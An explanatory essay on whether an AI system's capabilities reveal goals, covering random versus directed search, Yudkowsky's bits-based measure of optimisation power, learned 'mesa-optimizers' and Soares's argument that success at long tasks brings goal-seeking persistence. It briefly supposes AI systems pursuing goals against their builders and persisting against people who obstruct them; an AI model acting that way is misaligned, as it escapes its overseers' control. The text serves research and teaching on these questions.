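# Random search, directed search and the inference from an AI system's capabilities to its goals

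## Random search, directed search and learned systems: the basic ideas

The inference from capabilities to goals is an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. If a system reliably reaches outcomes that a random process would almost never reach, the argument goes, then luck is a poor explanation, and something must have steered towards those outcomes. Defenders of the argument add that whatever steers has something like a goal. Critics mostly agree that luck isn't the explanation but dispute the rest, and much of the dispute is about what "steering" means and when it took place. The answer matters because a system with goals of its own might pursue them against the wishes of the people who built it, and because it is far easier to test what a system can do than to find out what goals it has, if any.

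Random action achieves little, even over a very long time. Woodcock and Falletta's *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024) calculates what random typing could produce before the universe ends. According to Physics World, the model assumes a 30-key keyboard and a constant population of 200,000 chimpanzees, each typing one key a second, over about 10^100 years. A single chimpanzee has a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its roughly thirty-year lifetime, but all of them together never produce the works of Shakespeare. On these figures, they make about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes, enough to expect one particular string of 76 characters, or roughly a line of print. Each additional character multiplies the expected wait by 30.

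Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write pages of working computer code on request. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. There are many ways to write a correct proof, but correct proofs are still a vanishingly small share of all strings of the same length, so a random typist would almost certainly not produce one. This raises the question of what process, other than chance, produced the systems' proofs.

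The *search space* is the set of all candidates among which a process must find a solution. The candidates may be texts, sequences of actions or the internal settings of a neural network. The *random baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes that one assumes when nothing steers the process, such as the distribution that uniformly random keystrokes would produce. *Blind random search* draws candidates independently of how well earlier ones did. *Directed search* uses feedback, a gradient, a model of consequences or prior knowledge to raise the probability of trying good candidates.

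The baseline is a choice, and the result depends on it. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives the example of a rocket that carries rock samples from a distant planet back to Earth. Their arrival is very surprising if the samples were equally likely to end up anywhere in the space around the two planets. It is less surprising to someone who already knows where the rocket starts and how much energy its fuel will release. A claim that chance cannot explain an outcome is therefore always relative to a particular baseline. For typing or chess, most reasonable baselines agree well enough that the choice hardly matters, but in some other cases it does.

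### A lock with twenty digits

A combination lock with 20 dials, each marked from 0 to 9, has 10^20 combinations, and only one opens it. A thief who tries one random combination a second needs 10^20 seconds on average, more than two hundred times the age of the universe. Keeping a list of failures to avoid repeats only halves the expected time. People in this debate measure such improbabilities in bits. The improbability here is about 66 bits, because you would have to halve the set of combinations about 66 times to get down to one.

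Now suppose the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there and moves on to the second. Each dial takes at most ten tries, so the lock takes at most 200 tries to open, and 110 on average. The clicks split one 66-bit target into twenty targets of about 3.3 bits each, so the tries needed for each dial are added together instead of multiplied.

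This takes no foresight, or even a method for choosing digits. Suppose the thief spins each dial at random and forgets which digits have failed. Each dial then takes ten tries on average and the whole lock 200, which is still only about three minutes' work. The thief must just leave each dial alone once it has clicked. So even if every trial is random, a process that keeps partial successes can reach a target that blind random search would miss for many times the age of the universe.

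Not all feedback is enough to direct a search. The lock in good repair also gives feedback, since it either opens or stays shut, but a failed attempt rules out only one of 10^20 combinations and doesn't indicate which one to try next. The clicks help because they mark partial progress, which is due to the lock and not the thief's skill.

Someone who finds the lock open the next morning can be very confident that the thief didn't guess blindly. But they can't tell from the open lock whether the thief listened for clicks, worked out the combination from a drawing of the mechanism, or had it on a slip of paper. A thief with the slip of paper did no searching that night, though whoever first got hold of the combination may have searched for it.

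### What directed search needs, and where the goal is

The least demanding kind of directed search is keeping what works. Variants arise, some last longer or multiply faster than others, and the next round starts from the survivors. Natural selection works this way, through what Yudkowsky calls "the non-chance retention of chance mutations" in *Optimization* (2008), a founding text of this debate. Altair points out that evolution is extremely decentralised and has no target written down anywhere. One can still rank outcomes by how well they do under selection, but Altair prefers to call this an ordering rather than a "preference", which would suggest an agent with the ranking in its head.

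The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the current candidate improves its score fastest. Following it requires a numerical score and some way of working out how small changes would affect that score, but it removes the need to wait for a lucky variant. The process is like walking in thick fog by feeling the slope underfoot and always stepping downhill. Whether anything in the process represents a goal depends on the case. Altair describes a space probe that lands on the side of a crater and rolls to the bottom; gravity supplies the slope, and nothing anywhere represents the bottom. When a computer follows a gradient, programmers have usually written the score down as a formula, so the procedure does contain an explicit statement of what counts as better. It still has no foresight, so the walker may end up in a shallow hollow when there is a deep valley just over the next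 ridge.

Looking ahead requires a model of consequences. Before it moves, a chess program generates possible moves, works out the replies to them and evaluates the resulting positions. Trying a bad move in the model uses computing time but doesn't lose the game. The program has a goal in a fairly plain sense, because it picks moves by how well their predicted results meet its criterion for good positions.

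A system can search without having a goal, and it can have a goal without searching. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes processes that try out many candidates and select the best from controllers, which get only one attempt and have to correct their course as they go. A thermostat is a controller that stores a target temperature but compares no candidates. Natural selection compares enormous numbers of candidates without storing a target. Demski likens plants to very complex thermostats that can achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target stored inside them. A guided missile might even use a simple model of the world to track the object it is chasing and still compute its course from a formula, without searching. The chess program both stores a criterion and searches. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best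 known way to build a powerful one, but also that things start to look like agents somewhere before that stage.

### How training works, and where the searching happens

The AI systems in the argument are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, called "neurons". Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. For a given layout, the weights determine how the network responds to any input, and nobody writes them by hand.

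Training usually starts from random weights and then repeats the same cycle a very large number of times. The network receives some examples and produces outputs. The training program measures the error in those outputs, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. This method is called *gradient descent*. It works like the walker in the fog, except that the landscape has one dimension for each weight, and large models have billions of weights.

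The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the training of today's general-purpose models into two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the task is typically to predict what comes next. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often supply the reward. The model acts as a *policy*, a rule that turns what a system has observed into its next action, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Rewards can guide this process even if nobody knows how to do the task, as long as someone or something can recognise success.

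Search can happen in two places. *Training search* is the search over network weights that training carries out, and it certainly happens. *Inner search* is search that the trained system performs when it runs, by generating and comparing possible actions or plans. A trained system may not do this, because training might instead have found weights that turn each situation directly into a good response, with no alternatives considered.

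Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the most influential statement of the distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an "optimizer" as a system that internally searches a space of candidates for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training algorithms meet this definition. If a trained network also meets it, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and good results alone don't show that it is one. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle, but they call it "optimized" rather than an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

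Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction in biology. Evolution produced plants, which merely carry out the heuristics it gave them. It also produced human brains, which run their own searches, with objectives that differ from evolution's. Some people, for instance, decide not to have children. The analogy is loose, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that one search process can produce another that has a different objective.

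*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) draws the same distinction by when the computation happens. A planner that searches a tree of possible moves starts a new search for each decision, and with more computing time it can search deeper. A learned policy takes a lot of computation beforehand to fit it to a great many situations, but each new response then takes only a single pass through the network. How well the policy copes with an unfamiliar situation depends on how well it generalises from its training.

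Many systems combine search with learning. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, uses what it has learned to pick out promising moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches ahead from there. When it wins, the result is due partly to search during the game and partly to search done in training, before the game began. The final position on the board doesn't show how much each contributed.

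Something like inner search is sometimes visible in language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two models' responses to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. One model immediately gives the wrong answer, a sugar cube. The other, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks each against the clues and chooses coffee beans. At least on the page, this is a search over three candidates. It is much harder to tell whether networks also search within a single pass, with nothing written out.

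### The argument step by step

People who argue from capability to goals often take several of the steps below at once. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system reliably reaches outcomes of a certain kind, from many starting points.
2. On a reasonable random baseline, outcomes that good would almost never occur.
3. So chance does not explain the success, and directed search of some kind does.
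4. Directed search that favours an outcome amounts to steering towards that outcome.
5. The system itself does the steering, when it runs.
6. A system that steers towards an outcome when it runs has something like a goal.
7. Therefore the system has something like a goal.

Given a baseline, the first two premises can be checked by measurement, and the third step is hard to reject if they hold. The later steps are easier to dispute. "Steering" in premise 4 implies less than it seems to, because natural selection can steer in this sense even though nothing in the process represents the outcomes it favours. Premise 5 has to rule out the case of the thief with the slip of paper. Premise 6 depends on whether a "goal" is an outcome that behaviour keeps returning to, as with a plant, or a target that the system represents and uses to choose between options.

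There are four views about these steps. Yudkowsky treats hitting a tiny target in a huge search space as the mark of an optimisation process, and measures the process's power by how small the target is. Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system that succeeds at long tasks must keep reorienting towards some target. He concludes that it "wants" things in a behaviourist sense, meaning that it brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever its internal mechanism. Others reply that a system can be very good at working out which actions would achieve any end a user names and still have no end of its own. A fourth view, which builds on distinctions drawn by Hubinger and colleagues, by Demski and by Millidge, is that the search that explains a network's success may have taken place entirely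 in training. In that case the network, like the bottle cap, does not need a goal.

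## The view that improbable success reveals an optimiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on AI safety, set out this view in a series of blog posts in 2008. *Optimization* starts with a Toyota Corolla, which consists of roughly 10^29 atoms. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of those atoms are cars. If you tried a new random arrangement every Planck interval (about 5 × 10^-44 seconds), many times the age of the universe would pass before you hit on a wagon with wheels, let alone an engine. Most of the arrangements that we would still recognise as a car are also worse than the Corolla. For instance, shuffling the parts of its air conditioner would almost certainly stop the air conditioner from working.

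Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimised but not optimal, because better cars are possible. Only a minute share of possible arrangements are at least as good as the Corolla, and he explains its place among them by saying that an *optimisation process* produced it. He prefers this term to "optimiser" partly because it covers natural selection, which creationists leave out when they make a similar-sounding argument about rabbits. The term also allows for the fact that nobody builds a complicated machine alone, since something like a nuclear power plant depends on an economy and a history of science.

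Yudkowsky thinks this notion is all that a discussion of dangerous AI requires. If a program outputs a series of actions that wipes out humanity, it's no comfort to say that the program was mechanical and not really intelligent. A program that can barely steer the future can't do much harm or much good.

### Predicting the end without the steps

Yudkowsky takes his other main example from chess, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He is too weak a player to predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or to tell them from those of an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", since in any position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he believes that Kasparov is better, and from this he can make the testable prediction that their game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. He can predict this because he knows what Kasparov is trying to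 do and trusts him to do it well.

Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict the destination, and he would be just as confident if they set out from somewhere else in the city. People normally predict the end of a process by working through its steps, as astronomers do when they calculate where a planet will be. Here the end is much easier to predict than the steps, and he regards this as the distinctive sign of an optimisation process.

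A commenter objected that you can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without being able to calculate its path off the bumpers, even though gravity isn't intelligent. The best reply in the discussion is that rough odds for each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but rough odds for each move aren't enough to predict that Kasparov will win. If you simulated him by drawing each move from Yudkowsky's guesses, the simulated Kasparov would play no better than Yudkowsky. To predict the win, you have to add that Kasparov is trying to win. Water also never flows uphill under gravity in order to get further down later, whereas a chess player will give up a queen to force mate.

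Gas spreading through a room also has a predictable end and unpredictable steps, but it isn't being steered, because steering has to reach a target that is small relative to all the possible states. As one commenter pointed out, being 99.9999% sure that the gas will end up in a class containing 99.9999% of its possible states amounts to knowing nothing.

Another commenter raised a harder case, the thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, he wrote, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He thought there was nothing mysterious about Kasparov or the driver either. When the result stays the same while the actions vary, you can tell that a control system is at work, even if you can't see inside it. This supports Yudkowsky's inference but makes its conclusion more modest, since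 the control system may have no more of a goal than a thermostat has.

### The measure in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on the size of the target. Yudkowsky needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a random baseline P. The optimisation power of reaching outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log2 P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel give a small example in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and you achieve the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. A score of 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million.

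The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add, as with the dials of the lock. If an action can lead to several outcomes, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give it the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by probability.

A score for a single outcome can't separate skill from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 14 million scores almost 24 bits by luck. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that, if you know a plan's likely consequences, you can score the plan instead of the outcome by how few of all possible plans have expected results at least as good.

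Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have a formal version of this in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. They define the intelligence of a program relative to a baseline distribution over policies, a prior over ways the world might be, and a loss function, which gives a low number to good results. Leaving out the machinery specific to their theory, the score of a policy π is

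g(π) = −log2 P(a random policy has an expected loss no greater than that of π).

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well on average, the score is 10 bits. The lottery winner now scores 0 bits, because every way of choosing the numbers has the same expected return. All random choosers therefore do at least as well on average, and −log2 1 is 0. A single result is no longer enough to calculate a score, because you also need to know how the policy would have done in situations that never arose. That is hard to find out about a person but easier to estimate for a program that you can run thousands of times.

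### When it pays to talk of goals

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong but not conclusive evidence of an optimisation process, because the score measures how surprised you should be by the result if there is no such process. A commenter objected that a Bayesian should use the probability of the exact result, not of everything at least as good. The score also depends on how outcomes are ranked, and an observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can make anything look optimised. For example, any sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits of optimisation power if the observer supposed that a mind wanted exactly that sequence.

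Yudkowsky's safeguard is a condition about description length. Suppose you have to send someone a full record of what happened in as few bits as possible, and you may begin by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is. If the whole message, including that statement, becomes shorter, it's worth treating the system as an optimisation process. If it doesn't, talking about goals has no predictive benefit. With the thirty coin flips, naming the sequence that the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips themselves, so adding the claim that there is a mind makes the message longer.

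The driver example shows how positing an optimiser can shorten a description of behaviour. If a car could stop at any of 1,024 places in the city, naming one takes 10 bits. Saying that a capable driver is at the wheel takes, let us assume, another 30. If the car makes one trip and stops at the airport, describing a driver who wants to go there takes 40 bits, while naming the destination alone takes 10. If it makes twenty trips from different starting points and always stops at the airport, listing the destinations takes 200 bits, while describing the driver and the goal still takes only 40.

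There must also be no better description that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, you could say that it wants to land heads, but "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as much. Yudkowsky argues that goals belong in the description when disturbing a system can make your predictions of its intermediate steps wrong, but not your prediction of a narrow final outcome. If you close a road, for example, the car takes another route to the airport. A list of its usual turns no longer predicts its path, and the rule "it always stops at the airport" doesn't explain why the turns changed.

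Yudkowsky acknowledges that these conditions concern the observer's knowledge more than the thing observed. A powerful enough mind could predict human beings by modelling their brains as physical mechanisms, without referring to what they want. So on his account a system might count as an optimisation process for us but not for a better-informed observer. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the measure to learn what is happening inside a neural network.

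If the goal is unknown, an observer has to infer it from the same evidence that is supposed to show that there is one. Yudkowsky compares evidence to fuel, some of which is used to support the claim that an optimisation process exists, some to identify its target, and some to estimate its power. These conclusions must then explain the remaining evidence well, and preferably predict it in advance, with a gain in accuracy that outweighs the evidence already used. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) he adds that complicated goals should start with very low probabilities. His example is the hypothesis that the lottery *wanted* 6-39-45-46-48-36 to win on 28 October 2008.

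The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that, without a narrow enough prior over preferences, one could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preferences, although this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky's explanation is that most things we usefully describe as optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and that things of the same kind, such as humans, tend to have similar preferences. Early observations can therefore help predict later behaviour. Neither point obviously applies to a new kind of AI system, whose preferences, if it has any, nobody has observed for long.

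An observer can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing its final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space that contains flexible cables able to carry large currents without resistance at high temperatures. You could recognise the cables as an astonishingly good solution to the problem of moving electricity, and infer that something had optimised them, without having any idea what the electricity was for.

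### Whether the bits measure difficulty

Toby, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed two tasks in which a program must output ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all zeros and all ones qualify, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more files qualify, so success scores lower, by about a million bits if 2^1,000,000 of the possible files were good songs. But writing a good song takes much more of what people usually call intelligence than printing ten million zeros, which a few lines of code can do.

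Yudkowsky accepted the numbers. He replied that if you could only submit random files to a black box that returned yes or no, the identical bits really would be harder to find. They seem easy because you see that a short program will produce them, and your mind invents that program without apparent effort. He thinks the human sense of what is impressive is a complicated notion that should be built from the simpler notion of optimisation. He also conceded that, for a single problem, specifying the goal may not take a shorter message than specifying the output.

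This last concession matters most, because the ten million zeros are a larger version of the coin that always lands heads. "All zeros" describes the output completely without mentioning a goal. So by Yudkowsky's own conditions, a result can score almost ten million bits and still give no reason to posit an optimiser. The score would be lower under the baseline Kosoy and Appel suggest, a simplicity prior that makes shorter programs more probable. If a program of n bits has probability 2^-n, and a 100-bit program prints the zeros, then the zeros can score at most 100 bits. The song would probably score far higher, because nobody knows how to specify a good song so briefly.

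Another pair of tasks comes from *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Finding the number that you must add to one given number to get another is trivial. Finding a combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true can be extremely hard, and computer scientists know no method that is fast in every case. Yet if the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, they get the same score. Yudkowsky grants in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* that some spaces are easier to search than others, but how easy a space is depends on the searcher. Natural selection moves down a smooth slope one small step at a time, while a human engineer can work out the shape of the slope and jump. Yudkowsky sees no absolute standard except random selection, so he uses it as his base case. The bits therefore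 measure how hard a task is for random search, which is what one needs to rule out luck, but they don't measure how much cleverness the task took.

Effort doesn't enter the formula either. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that the best algorithm by this measure is usually exhaustive search, which tries every candidate and can't miss the best one. Participants in the 2012 discussion partly answered this by noting that the formula applies to outcomes a system achieves. Someone who tries every combination of the twenty-dial lock, one a second, won't open it in a lifetime, and so scores nothing. The score therefore depends on the algorithm, its hardware and its deadline. But then the same exhaustive search gets a different score after ten years than after ten minutes.

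Yudkowsky's own remedy was to define intelligence as *efficient* optimisation and divide the bits by the resources used. On this view evolution is stupid by human standards, because it needed billions of years and an entire planet. He soon admitted that the division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But the second is probably the better mind, because a blind searcher gains only one bit by doubling the number of tries, and would need about a trillion times as many tries to go from 40 bits to 80. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

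Effort also depends on where you start counting. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, optimised once, when they wrote the program, but the program had to search afresh in every game. Yudkowsky notes that a person who sees how the program works will be no more impressed by all of its solutions together than by the writing of the program.

Success can also come from knowledge or luck rather than ability. Another commenter wrote that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can suddenly bring about far more than Einstein can, because he can think of some useful actions that don't occur to Einstein. Hanson had similarly asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in one arbitrary domain, and that it has to work efficiently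 across many domains. This doesn't fully answer the password example, since money is useful in many domains. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* offered a better test, which is to change the surroundings but not the agent. Closing the bank would remove the village idiot's advantage but leave Einstein's intact. For the same reason, anyone inferring an ability from an AI system's success needs to see the system succeed in more than one setting.

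The score can also be absurdly low. An AI might have the sole goal that a particular coin not land heads on its next flip. It might vaporise the coin, then surround the sun with solar collectors to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The AI would score only one bit, because the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads.

### Rankings or utilities

*How to measure optimisation power* opens with a related complaint, that the bits measure how hard it is to find a solution as good as this one but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reply was that the measure is not at fault, because the problem itself leaves little room for improvement. Still, a ranking doesn't record whether the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst.

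*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, shows that the loss can lead to odd results. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities (numerical values) of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is log2(3/2), about 0.58 bits. Another gives even chances of the best and worst outcomes. Its expected utility is only 2, but its average score is higher, about 0.79 bits.

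In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they had tried to replace the ranking with utilities. The difficulty is that utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, are on a scale whose zero and unit are matters of convention. You can add the same number to all of them, or multiply them all by the same positive number, and they still represent the same preferences. A sensible score mustn't change when you do this. Their solution was to measure every utility from that of the worst outcome, and to ask what fraction of the expected utility under the baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

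OP(x) = −log2 [ Σ P(y)(u(y) − u_min), summed over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y ].

This formula is unaffected by changes of zero and unit, but it depends heavily on the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores log2(7/4), about 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises that score to about 1.58 bits, although nothing about the world or the achievement has changed. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say the problem is that scores can become arbitrarily low. On the formula as they write it, the score instead approaches the one based on rankings, which is hardly better, since the formula was meant to avoid relying on rankings. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. They wanted the second best of three outcomes to earn more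 credit the closer it comes to the best, but it always scores zero, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum.

They also examined an approach by John Wentworth that turns utilities into probabilities. In this approach, the number of extra bits one action has over another equals its extra expected utility, so multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies that difference by ten.

The follow-up explains why the search was so hard. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed six requirements. The score should vary continuously, be unaffected by a change of unit, be unaffected by a change of zero, be zero when expected utility stays the same, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average correctly over mixtures of actions. They proved that any score meeting all six is just expected utility on some scale, so it adds little. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory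 of agents, suggested dropping the requirement about mixtures. His score is the smallest disturbance to the baseline probabilities that would produce an expected result at least as good, so an action gets no extra credit for disturbing those probabilities more than necessary.

Altair, commenting on the original post, doubted that optimisation needs utilities. An agent needs them to decide between gambles, such as a 70% chance of something good and a 60% chance of something better, with different risks. Gradient descent and natural selection don't choose between gambles and only move things up a ranking. If Altair is right, Yudkowsky's score isn't flawed for using only a ranking, but a high score is then evidence of optimisation and not yet of an agent that weighs gambles against each other.

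### The choice of baseline

All these scores depend on a baseline of what would have happened without the optimiser, and this is the measure's weakest point. The size of the search space alone can dominate the score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of looking for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. Allowing programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one makes no practical difference, but if all allowed programs are equally likely under the baseline, the larger limit adds some 72 billion bits to the score for the same answer.

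One could replace equal probabilities with an observer's beliefs, but then the score depends on what the observer knows. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker found it strange that learning more about an agent's inner workings should make its results count as less optimised. The reply gave the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Suppose you think a room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits however well you understand how it works, because the score depends only on your beliefs about the room without the robot. If you became surer that the room would have stayed untidy, the score would go up.

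Another participant still thought it odd for a fact about the world to depend on an imagined alternative, and argued that finding the right alternative is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so any baseline has to include a lot about the surroundings. The defender of the robot suggested preparing the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only once. That works for 11 bits if you repeat it several thousand times. The 66 bits of the lock would take far too many repetitions, so the baseline has to come from a model of what would happen by chance.

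Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, raises a deeper objection, using Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport. The natural baseline is a friend who turns at random at every junction, but this differs from what the passenger believes. He may give equal odds to left and right at each corner, yet he is confident that whatever turns the friend takes will lead to the airport. To get the random baseline, he has to forget that the friend is trying to get somewhere while remembering everything else about the city and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to determine what to forget. If so, the measure can confirm that something is an agent only after you have found it by other means.

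A commenter answered that some cases don't require such forgetting. If you climb a hill expecting forest and see a grid of suburban houses, your earlier expectations are the baseline for your surprise. For other cases, he proposed comparing what a system does with the average over everything it could have done. The optimiser is then only one of very many possibilities, so it hardly affects the average. He admitted that this requires a way to weight the possibilities, and thought that optimisation only has meaning relative to some expectation. Demski remained sceptical that there is a satisfying mathematical way to remove an agent from the baseline without detecting it first.

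With an AI system, it is fairly easy to test how much the program contributes to an outcome. Researchers know which program they are testing, and can replace its outputs with random ones and compare the results. But this measures the program as a whole, so the score would be the same whether the program steered towards the outcome while it ran or repeated what an earlier search had found.

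## The view that success at long tasks brings goal-like behaviour

A program that only repeats what an earlier search found should have difficulty when its circumstances change. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on a similar idea in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. While Yudkowsky's measure starts from a single improbable outcome, Soares starts from long tasks that repeatedly run into unforeseen problems.

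By 2023 language models could do a great deal without seeming to want anything, and people were asking when those who had expected AI "agents" would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He thinks that being bad at long tasks and not seeming to want anything are more or less the same fact. If he is right, models that become good at long tasks will also start to behave as though they want things, so the behaviour of the 2023 models offered little reassurance about later ones.

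Soares argues that a long project will meet obstacles its plan didn't allow for, because the world is large and surprising and nobody can see most of it. After each obstacle there are many ways to carry on, but only a few still lead to the intended result. A system that wandered off in a new direction every time would almost never get there. So a system that repeatedly gets there must be able to turn back towards the same target after each obstacle. Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he considers its connection to success at long tasks almost a tautology.

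### Why not write the whole plan in advance?

The argument assumes that a fixed script isn't enough for a long task. Soares defended this assumption in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an earlier post on LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine replacing a biologist with a list of instructions. The list would have to cover every possible result of the first experiment, then every possible result of whichever experiment came next, and so on. For 30 experiments with ten possible results each, a complete list would cover 10^30 sequences of results, while the biologist only has to think about the 30 results that occur.

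It also isn't easy to find a good plan by generating many and picking one. A speaker in the same post says that the space of plans is exponentially large and most of them don't work, whereas people imagine that if they asked an AI for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable.

A much shorter list might sometimes be enough, though. If the right response to a surprise depends only on that surprise, then 30 stages with ten possible surprises each need 300 rules, rather than one for each of the 10^30 possible sequences. The list becomes impractically long when the next step depends on everything that came before, as it usually does in research. The 300 rules would also not cover a surprise that neither the programmer nor the training process allowed for.

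The argument also applies less clearly to design work. A system might produce a design for a rocket engine in one go and leave engineers to build a prototype, find its faults and come back with a better specification. The engineers, rather than the system, would then keep bringing the project back to its target.

### The blender and the chess program

We don't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples. It blends whatever you put in it and stops when you unplug it. Soares, adapting an example from Yudkowsky, imagines a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. We might start talking about that blender's goals, even if we had no idea what was going on inside it.

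A strong chess program wins however you move. Soares regards this as the same thing as reliably steering the board into positions where you are checkmated, which counts as wanting in his sense. He treats wanting as a matter of degree, and thinks chess programs have a little of it because a game of chess is a longer task than some, though much simpler than running an engineering project.

In the comments on Soares's post, a reader objected that a chess program does nothing to stop you if you overturn the board, swap the pieces around or refuse to make its moves for it. The reader argued that if the program still counts as wanting to win, we can infer nothing from a system's wants about how it will behave in the real world, and that if it doesn't, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

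One reply to the objection is to specify the obstacles. The chess program can deal with any legal move but not with someone interfering with the board. Wanting in the behaviourist sense is then relative to a range of obstacles, much as a score in bits is relative to a baseline. A system that runs a project in the world has to cope with a far wider range, which may well include people who get in its way. But this only partly answers the objection, because a system that persists against one kind of obstacle may not persist against another.

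### Thirty obstacles

Suppose a task has 30 independent obstacles, each with ten ways to carry on, only one of which leads towards the target. A system that chooses at random gets past each obstacle with probability 1/10, so it completes the task once in 10^30 attempts on average. An outcome that unlikely corresponds to about 100 bits of optimisation power.

A lock with 30 dials would give the same score, and a thief who had the combination could open it without searching, so the number alone is no better as evidence than the ones Yudkowsky's measure produces. Soares's argument has an advantage when the obstacles change so that the right choices are different on every attempt. A list of 30 choices that worked on Monday then has one chance in 10^30 of working on Tuesday. If a system succeeds on both days, something must be fitting its actions to the circumstances while it runs, because neither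 luck nor a single stored answer would explain both successes.

This supports the fifth premise of the argument from capabilities to goals, that the system itself does the steering, but it doesn't show how the system steers. A table of 300 reactions, all fixed during training, would also succeed on both days if it covered every obstacle that came up. Soares doesn't have to rule this out, because he counts any system that keeps reaching the outcome as wanting it. Someone who takes "goal" to mean a target the system represents internally would need further evidence.

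The variety of the obstacles matters more than their number. If the same trick gets past all 30, a system relying on luck to find it has a 1 in 10 chance of completing the task. The observer also has to pick the target beforehand, as with Yudkowsky's measure.

The same arithmetic suggests why long tasks favour persistence. A system that gets past each obstacle 90% of the time will get past all 30 on only about 4% of attempts. If it notices its failures and can make one more independent try at each obstacle, it will get past each one 99% of the time and complete the task about 74% of the time. So a training process that rewards completing long tasks will strongly reward noticing failures and trying again. With a single obstacle, the same habit would raise the success rate only from 90% to 99%.

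### A different target from the one in training

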